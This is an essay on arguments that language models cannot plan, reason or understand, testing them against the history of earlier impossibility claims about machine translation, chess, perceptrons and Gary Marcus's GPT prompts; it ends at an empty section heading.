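# Arguments that language models cannot plan, reason or reach general intelligence, and the record of earlier impossibility claims

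## What do the arguments say, and what would make one of them fail?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and such programs can now answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. For as long as they have existed, some researchers in AI, linguistics and psychology have argued that they will never do certain things because their design lacks something the task requires, such as a model of the world, contact with it, or deliberate reasoning. People made similar arguments about earlier machines, and many of those turned out to be wrong.

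### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces need not be meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while the older GPT-3 treats 940 as one token and 941 as two, "9" and "41" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Millière and Buckner think this explains much of why such models struggle with long sums. An arithmetic mistake may therefore come from how the model splits numbers, so it isn't enough to prove a deep defect.

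Given some tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Germany is", to take the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts the highest probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and less again on "Paris". These next-token probabilities also fix the probability of any whole text, by multiplication:

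P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xₖ is the token in position k, and the bar means "given". If "Berlin" has probability 0.9 after those five words, and a full stop has probability 0.8 after "Berlin", the two-token ending has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Researchers call a model that works this way autoregressive.

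The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any distribution over sequences, including the distribution of texts that a perfect planner would write. So it doesn't rule out any ability by itself. If autoregressive models have a limit, it comes from how the network computes each factor or from what training can teach it.

The network is nearly always a transformer, a 2017 design whose central operation, self-attention, weighs how much each earlier token matters to the current one (which noun "it" refers to, for instance). Pretraining sets the billions of adjustable numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how predictions are scored. The model is given the first three words, and the score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned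 to "chocolate". A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.11, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss is the average score over all tokens, and training nudges the adjustable numbers to reduce it, over trillions of tokens of text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or a human rater scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. When the score depends on the final answer to a hard problem, models learn to write out long intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

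The second stage of training makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a composite measure of capability as 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). An argument about what a model can learn by predicting text therefore covers only the first stage of its training. Prediction remains the foundation, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

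### The predictor and the system around it

People use "language model" both for the network and for the products that companies build on it, which causes a lot of confusion. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) asked readers to distinguish the two. The "bare-bones" model is a function that only maps a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. A chatbot puts this function inside two loops, as Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. The inner loop samples tokens until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Builders can then add images, web pages, the ability to run code, or a robot. In SayCan, a robot-control system from 2022, the language model rates how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge when there is a spill. A separate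 perception module rates how feasible each action currently is, and the robot attempts the action with the best combined rating.

Shanahan's 2022 paper concerns when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word becomes more appropriate as a system gains ways of acting on the world and finding things out from it. Some readers took the paper to mean that language models are "just" next-token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs, but Shanahan rejected that reading.

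Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just" with an analogy. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers went on to improve it as a toy. In the same way, a predictor that a company goes on to optimise for answering questions becomes a question-answerer. This seems right about the model's purpose, but it doesn't show that its answers are any good. Their other example, which is stronger, compares a model trained on baseball with one trained on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the second can give instructions for whisking an egg. A description that fits every language model, good or bad, doesn't show what a particular one can do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from such a description that a model lacks an ability.

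### The common form, and four ways it can turn out

The better arguments avoid the slide by naming a specific missing part. Call the part M and the capability C:

1. The system lacks M.
2. C requires M.
3. So the system cannot have C.

Five versions matter most today.

- Errors: a long correct answer requires some way of undoing mistakes, and a model that writes token by token has none, so its small errors multiply (the AI researcher Yann LeCun has put this into a formula).
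- Planning: a good first step requires looking ahead to the goal, and the model only ever picks the next token.
- Systematic reasoning: coping with new combinations of familiar parts requires rules that apply whatever the parts are, and the model has only patterns from its training text.
- World models: predicting what an action will do requires an internal representation of the situation, and the model represents only which words tend to follow which.
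- Grounding: using words reliably about things requires contact with the things, and the model's training supplied only more words.

The form is valid. Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, so a critic who turns out to be wrong was wrong about a premise, or else the system changed. That leaves four possible outcomes:

1. The system turned out to have M. Researchers looked inside and found it, or training had produced it without anybody designing it in.
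2. The system reached C without M, so C never required it.
3. Builders added M. Both premises may have been true of the system the critic described, and the diagnosis may even have told the builders what to do. A forecast that language models would never do C fails all the same.
4. The argument held. The system still lacks C, and lacks it for the reason given.

These grades need care, partly because C has to mean something a system can do reliably, and a test score may not establish that. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. One research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to give away the correct answer. When the group removed this clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of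 random guessing. It would have been wrong to conclude that BERT had reached C without M, because BERT didn't have C. Memorised answers cause the same problem. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for an intelligent adult by looking up replies its programmers had stored in advance, and a model whose training text contained the exam questions may be doing something similar.

What counts as "the system" also matters. If a chatbot does sums by calling a calculator, a critic can correctly say that the bare model still cannot add. Whether the argument survives depends on whether it was about the bare model or the whole chatbot, which is why Shanahan's distinction is important.

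The verdict that an argument held is also provisional in most cases. Models would keep failing if the argument were sound, but they might also keep failing because engineers haven't solved the problem yet, or because of something mundane like the splitting of 941.

### Why "C requires M" is the weak point

Different mechanisms can produce the same ability, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs reached grandmaster strength by searching enormous numbers of positions, where a human master examines a few closely. A critic in 1960 might have argued that computers could never play strong chess because it requires a master's intuition, which they lack. That argument would have failed, even though computers did lack the intuition, because strong chess didn't require it.

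This is a threat because the second premise usually rests on the observation that people do C by means of M, which shows only that M is one way of getting C. To show that M is necessary, the critic needs an argument from the task itself, one that would apply to any system attempting it. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the open question of whether these models, even if they form no concepts of the human kind, could use their vast systems of statistical correlations to produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding.

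M may also be necessary for one capability and irrelevant to another. Shanahan thinks contact with the world matters for belief, since a believer must be able to revise beliefs on evidence. But deduction doesn't depend on what the words refer to. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. So a lack of grounding is no objection to saying that a language model reasons deductively. Shanahan worried instead about whether its deductions can be trusted. A theorem prover's steps mirror the logic of the problem, whereas a language model's valid arguments might be imitation that sometimes goes wrong. He said that "maybe" further scaling could make the model's performance indistinguishable from a theorem prover's.

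Critics can defend the premise that a capability C requires a property M by defining M so loosely that anything with C counts as having M, but this makes the premise uninformative. If "having a world model" just means predicting the world well, then good prediction requires a world model by definition. The premise is informative only if one can check for M without checking for C.

### Can it do the task, does it understand, does it work as people do?

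In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether enlarging models like GPT-3 would lead to human-level AI. Aaronson published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker began by separating the cognitive science question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling up such models is the way to build better AI, or whether it needs other mechanisms, such as a knowledge database.

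Pinker had good evidence that language models don't learn language the way children do. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children also need a social setting. The hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up spoken language from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text alone. As Pinker said, this doesn't settle whether engineers could build a machine that matches human abilities. He gave aeroplanes as an example of a machine that can match or exceed a natural system while working differently.

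Pinker nevertheless doubted that larger models would stop making silly blunders, because huge training sets would "at best compensate" for the lack of a world model. This argument has the common form but includes a concession, because if enough data can compensate for the lack of a world model, then a world model is not strictly required. The remaining dispute is about how far data can compensate. Aaronson expected experience to decide much of this. He wrote that by the end of the decade we would know far more about whether such models develop effective representations of the outside world, reject absurd premises, or generate original proofs and scientific hypotheses.

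Answering the other two questions doesn't settle whether a system understands. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly without ever having felt a tickle. Someone who holds that understanding requires the sensation can grant every capability on Aaronson's list and still deny that the model understands. The question bears on capability only when someone claims that a system without understanding will fail at some task. "Understanding" is then another candidate for M, and the critic has to define it well enough for others to look for it.

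### One design, or every machine?

The arguments also differ in how much they rule out. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a 2022 essay in which Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human thinking, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". This claim is strong, but it covers only systems whose training data is language, so it doesn't apply to a model that also learns from images or a robot's sensors. Other claims concern the autoregressive design or training on next-token prediction, and a system can have one without the other. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates failures caused by the architecture from those caused by the training method, and a new training method could fix only the latter.

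Claims about all machines need a different sort of reply. Aaronson offered a thought experiment about a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. If the mind is a kind of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, and most people would call it superintelligent. Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up is negligible in a search through exponentially many theories, and that science has to wait for experiments anyway. Aaronson replied that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search even at normal speed. Aaronson has the stronger argument about the search, though science does have to wait for experiments. But the thought experiment doesn't show whether a larger GPT-3 would get anywhere near Einstein, so one can believe that thinking machines are possible and still think language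 models are a dead end.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing researchers from May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. It asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense", and deliberately left "understand" undefined. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% did not. These figures come from the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had, though writers often attribute them to all 480 people who completed the survey. The sample's heavy American tilt affected the result, since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, against 31% in Europe. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or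 from sensors and actuators, so for a fair number of respondents the obstacle was training on text alone.

Other questions in the survey dealt more directly with capability. Only 17% thought scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Half thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. So about half of these researchers accepted some version of "C requires M".

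## What became of earlier claims that machines could not do something?

Three arguments from the 1960s and early 1970s are specific enough to check. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's was about translation, Hubert Dreyfus's was about digital computers in general, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's was about an early kind of neural network. All four critics identified real weaknesses in the machines of their day, but each was also wrong about something he expected of later machines.

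### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was one of the first people to work on machine translation full time. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. In his example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." English speakers immediately understand that the pen is a playpen. Someone translating the sentence into French has to understand this too, because French has different words for a playpen and a writing pen.

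Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable an electronic computer to work out that "pen" in "The box was in the pen" means a playpen. Readers can work it out because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and this general knowledge of the world isn't in a dictionary or a grammar. He considered the reply that engineers could also give the machine a universal encyclopedia, but dismissed it as fantasy because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

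For a long time Bar-Hillel looked right. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) reports that American government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. In 1966 a report distributed by the National Academy of Sciences found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no prospect of any. Bar-Hillel attributed the early optimism to researchers having quickly solved a large number of problems, but only the easiest ones.

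Current language models translate the sentence correctly, so the claim about every imaginable program was false. It's harder to say whether his reason was also wrong. The example is famous, so the answer may have been in the models' training data. A program could also pick the right meaning without any information about sizes, because "toy" and "Little John" are both associated with playpens.

A better test keeps the word associations fixed while changing the answer. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and his colleagues proposed questions built on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A translator into French has to know which noun is meant, because the two differ in gender. In 2020 GPT-3 answered nearly nine in ten of these questions correctly. Many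 of them were in its training text, but OpenAI found that leaving those out of the test lowered the score only slightly. It's hard to see how a model could do this without something that serves as knowledge of sizes.

Bar-Hillel was probably right that good translation needs facts about the world, but he was wrong to think that a machine couldn't have them. He assumed that somebody would have to write the facts down. Nobody did, but training on a vast amount of text produced a usable substitute, so this is a case where the system turned out to have what he said it would lack.

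### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, extended Bar-Hillel's point about infinitely many facts to most of what people do. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, through his brother Stuart, who worked there. He was hired to evaluate an AI programme headed by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared the field to alchemists who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

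Dreyfus began with how people play chess. A player whose remarks Newell and Simon had recorded says he notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and then works through what would happen if he attacked it. Computers can do the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But he thought the player could not have noticed the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender, because Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider well under 100 positions per move. Dreyfus argued that the player relied on what he called fringe consciousness, in which cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness and make some areas look promising or dangerous.

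Dreyfus also said that people can tell what is essential in a problem from what isn't. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program for logic puzzles used this distinction, but only because they had sorted its twelve operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that a program that had to do the sorting itself would need a further program to plan the sorting, and so on without end.

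Finally, people tolerate ambiguity, leaving a word's meaning vague until something depends on it. The context that determines a word's meaning is made up of other words whose meanings are also in question. A machine that must settle all the other meanings before it can settle any one of them can never start.

Dreyfus thought digital computers couldn't do any of this because they handle only separate, fully explicit pieces of information. His example was betting on horses. Age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, but sometimes it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No list of such possibilities is complete, so a machine that tried to examine them all would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes bet worse than an intelligent person.

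He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | word-by-word dictionaries, pure trial and error | programmable | already done by then |
| Non-formal | riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | totally intractable | digital computers translate and recognise faces and handwriting |
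| Simple formal | nim, checkers, reading a typed page | programmable | done |
| Complex formal | chess, Go, proofs in undecidable areas of mathematics | possible only to a small extent | programs beat the champions at both games and prove new theorems |

He wrote that significant progress on the non-formal and complex formal activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. This forecast failed, since digital computers now do these things.

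In the more careful 1972 book, Dreyfus attributed the field's optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works with something like on/off switches, that the mind processes bits of information by formal rules, that all knowledge can be put into such rules, and that the world consists of facts independent of one another. He thought the neurophysiological evidence had already gone against the first. The other three were philosophical. If knowledge can't be turned into rules, or facts can't be separated from their context, then nobody can write the program researchers hoped to write. He called further significant progress "extremely unlikely" and said that the ways humans cope with a situation could not, in principle, be programmed with "presently conceivable techniques".

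Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer can simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, but said this would not be a heuristic program, the kind built from rules of thumb that Simon and Minsky had in mind. He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn. Language models are neural networks that learned to use English without a programmer writing down the rules. So the argument against hand-written rules doesn't apply to them, although the 1965 forecast did. For everyday language, builders replaced the approach Dreyfus had criticised. Whether their networks contain anything like fringe consciousness is a separate question, which can only be answered by looking inside them.

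### What he said about chess

Dreyfus is reputed to have said that computers would never play decent chess. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts what followed. Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt in 1967, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence underneath. Dreyfus protested that the sentence described the programs of the time and was never a prediction.

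Dreyfus was right about the sentence. It comes at the end of a review of existing programs, so "can" does not mean "will ever be able to". But he also argued in the same paper that programs have to cut down their search and will sometimes discard the winning line, and therefore "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he called this only a practical objection in the case of chess, since a machine could in principle calculate every line of play. He then argued that a program relying on rules of thumb would still face a limit in principle, because a precise definition of "danger" on the board uses terms that depend on which pieces are in danger.

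By 1972 Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving, and Dreyfus wrote that this was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. That remark counts against him more than the famous sentence does. He never said that a computer couldn't become champion, but he did treat a pause in progress as confirmation of his theory, and progress later resumed.

One of Papert's two good replies to the theory itself was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus classed checkers as programmable and chess as not, arguing that a machine could search checkers deeply enough. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The difference is big, but it is one of degree, and a faster computer makes it matter less. Dreyfus had also said that checkers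 programs could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Even with only five moves to choose from each time, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'", and asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

His other reply was that people's impressions of how their own minds work don't show how a machine must get the same result. A 1973 review of the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books developed this point. Some of the abilities Dreyfus listed, such as telling the essential from the inessential, are more or less what solving a problem is, so saying that machines lack them only restates the claim that machines can't solve the problem, without giving a reason. Others, such as the experience of a position "organising itself" around a promising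 idea, may well be beyond a machine, but Dreyfus hadn't shown that a machine needs them. This seems to me the decisive objection to the chess argument.

IBM's computer Deep Blue confirmed this in 1997 by beating the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon had forecast in 1957 that this would take ten years, but it took forty. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. This was what Dreyfus called counting out, on a scale he hadn't anticipated, and it let Deep Blue beat the champion without meeting the supposed requirement. Later programs are a little more like Dreyfus's chess player. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It searched tens of thousands of positions a second, while the conventional program it defeated searched tens of millions.

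Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a similar mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In what he labelled a speculation, he wrote that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He argued that a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He had given up this view by 1996, when he told the *New York Times* after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

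### How much of the diagnosis was right?

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who assessed several famous AI predictions in 2012, were still impressed by Dreyfus's 1965 paper. Dreyfus had no background in AI and contradicted most experts. Yet he saw that the field kept repeating a cycle of early success, large promises and disappointment. He also saw that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle, and that people rely on context and on unconscious processes that the programs of the day lacked. In their view, his main error was to take these points too far, and he failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods.

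A critic who always predicts failure will be right most of the time in a slow period, so Dreyfus's correct short-term forecasts count for little. It matters more whether the programs failed for the reasons he gave, and there is good evidence that they did. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes how researchers had by then spent more than ten years on the commonsense knowledge problem. Programs worked in small artificial worlds, such as a table with coloured blocks on it, but nobody could extend them to ordinary life because nobody could write down what people know about it. The brothers had an interest in telling the story this way, but their opponents had come to say much the same. Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the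 hardest problems science had ever taken on. Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks program, lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students.

Dreyfus's argument held for programs made of hand-written rules and facts, but he wrongly thought it applied to digital computers however they were programmed.

### Perceptrons

In 1968, Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem had no solution because one algorithm had failed to solve it. Papert and Minsky came close to doing the same in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, though their central results were theorems.

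The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the 1950s as a machine that learns to classify patterns. The version that Minsky and Papert analysed takes as input a grid of points, each lit or dark. Simple detectors each check some of the points and output 0 or 1. A final unit multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training changes only the weights. Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine can compute if each detector can check only a limited number of points.

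Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of lit points on a grid of n points is odd (parity), a perceptron needs at least one detector that looks at all n. They also proved that no fixed limit on the number of points per detector is enough to tell whether the lit points form a single piece (connectedness) on grids of every size. These are serious restrictions, because the perceptron's appeal was that it could combine many small local observations into a judgement about the whole picture.

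The smallest interesting case of parity has two points and is known as exclusive-or: the answer should be "yes" if exactly one point is lit. Suppose each detector looks at one point. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two points (1 if lit, 0 if dark), w₁ and w₂ for the weights and t for the threshold. The machine says "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, so the four possible pictures give four conditions:

- both dark, answer "no": 0 ≤ t
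- only the first lit, answer "yes": w₁ > t
- only the second lit, answer "yes": w₂ > t
- both lit, answer "no": w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

The proof for n points averages the machine's total over all pictures with exactly m lit points. If no detector depends on more than k points, this average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

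A second layer removes the difficulty. Unit a outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, unit b outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the final unit outputs 1 when a − b > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | a − b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Minsky and Papert knew that perceptrons could be extended to more layers. At the end of *Perceptrons*, they reported that they had not found any really interesting class of such machines, by thinking or by reading. They gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

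The case against perceptrons may also have done the most damage. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that Rosenblatt's funding ran out, that he had trouble publishing, and that by 1970 almost everyone in AI considered neural networks dead. They attribute much of this to a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking things into parts, an explanation that fits their own philosophical views. They also point out that perceptrons needed a great deal of computation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems in logic with relatively little.

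Early neural networks lacked a practical way to train their middle layers, because it was unclear which earlier weights should change when the final answer was wrong. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, works backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. All of today's language models are many-layered networks trained this way. The theorems about one-layer perceptrons still hold, but the conjecture about multilayer machines failed because backpropagation made those machines practical to train.

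The Dreyfus brothers were pleased to see neural networks return but didn't expect much from them. They wrote that the networks might simply be "getting a deserved chance to fail". They doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many rules, and people agree on which rule is sensible because they have similar purposes and lives. A designer can restrict a network to generalisations the designer finds reasonable, but the network will then lack the common sense to adapt to other contexts. They suggested that a network might need the size and architecture of a human brain. To learn from its own experience as people do, it would also have to have human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks from the opposite side, for lacking the structured symbols that they thought systematic reasoning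 requires.

Language models have no body and no needs, yet they continue most patterns in a way a person would find sensible. This is probably because they learned from text written by people, which already contained human judgements about what resembles what. The brothers' underlying problem remains, however. A trained network can fit all its examples and still have learned a rule that nobody intended, as BERT did when it relied on the word "not".

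## What became of specific predictions about language models?

Critics of language models have an advantage over Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus because they can type a question into a model and publish its answer. Anyone can then ask later models the same question, so this part of the record is fairly easy to check.

### Marcus's prompts

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as an experiment on the old philosophical question of whether a mind can learn everything from experience or needs some structure to begin with. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, with no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects, space or time. Marcus praised its fluency and was impressed that it continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But it couldn't add one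 trophy to two, and it lost track of where things were. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

GPT-3 came out a few months later, with over a hundred times as many parameters. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, described six of its failures in areas such as biological, physical and social reasoning (Marcus and Davis 2020). They reported that GPT-3 could answer one of the failed questions correctly if they reworded it as multiple choice. They thought this helped little, since a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

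Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six that GPT-3 had failed, and tried them all on the newest version of GPT-3. By his marking it got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict one is, and four and a half of the six. Here are four of them:

| Prompt, shortened | Original continuation | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
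| Two trophies on a table, then one more: the total is | five (GPT-2) | three |
| I left my keys at the pub and went home. My keys are now | in a tower in England (GPT-2) | in my purse |
| You add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it | you are now dead (GPT-3) | you take a sip to see if the taste has suffered |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | I have a lot of clothes (GPT-3) | at the dry cleaner's |

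GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly soon after its release in March 2023.

Alexander, a blogger, thought this was part of a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and a critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails. The critic argues that these tasks need true intelligence, which a pattern-matcher lacks. A year or two later a bigger pattern-matcher does them, and the critics move on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander wrote that Marcus might be right that language models lack something essential, but that none of the published failures was evidence of it, because they kept disappearing in the next model. He compared them to a flaw in ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that would greet you again in the middle of a conversation. A programmer could have fixed that without bringing ELIZA any closer to intelligence.

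His full title credits the improvement to size. But OpenAI had also trained the newer GPT-3 on human feedback, so his comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but denied that anything fundamental had changed. He argued that they still lacked "cognitive models of the world", so he and Davis would always be able to find new failures of the same kinds. People had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's reasoning. Davis got this method to fail on his first try by asking when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that it would take nine months, because that is how long it takes for a new cow to be born.

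Marcus also passed on a good objection from Davis. Alexander had tested only questions that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one had got worse at anything. If a model has a random 40% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about 40% of the questions it failed right on a second try, without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the GPT-3 article, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had got worse. The objection doesn't explain GPT-4's result, though, because a model with a 40% chance on each question would get fifteen out of fifteen about once in a million attempts.

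The other worry is that models had learned the published answers. OpenAI kept its training data secret, and *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, had already suggested that the company might be patching embarrassing examples one at a time. GPT-3 used to invent stories to explain meaningless correlations, but by March 2022 it gave the same sensible reply every time. The best check is to change the question. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of patching, and a few people who reworded the prompts for GPT-4 got equally good answers. These tests were informal, but they make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement.

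Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world, so such mistakes may not show that GPT-3 lacked one either.

### The table, the sum and the bear

Marcus had mostly described what existing models got wrong, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a claim about all future ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained purely on text, even "your GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

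By the following year language models were answering the question correctly. Current models' answers also mention that friction carries the object along unless somebody jerks the table. The interview may have helped, since its transcript is a text that explains the point. But LeCun's premise was doubtful from the start, because physics textbooks describe many blocks resting on moving surfaces, and a model can combine facts that no single text states together. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he still held the broader view behind his example in March 2024, that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and not from language.

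The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar claim in 2020. They imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages without encountering the things they write about. When a bear chases one of them and she asks what to do with the sticks she has grabbed, the octopus can't give useful advice. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender and Koller supported their claim in an appendix by testing GPT-2 on prompts about the bear and simple arithmetic. GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. Bender and Koller wrote that this was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

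The arithmetic claim had failed before they presented the paper at a conference that July, because OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3 in May. Given some worked examples in the prompt, the model got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 can't have been looking up the answers.

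Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller because chatbots have trained on many pages about bear attacks, while their octopus had never encountered anything like one.

### A bet on pictures

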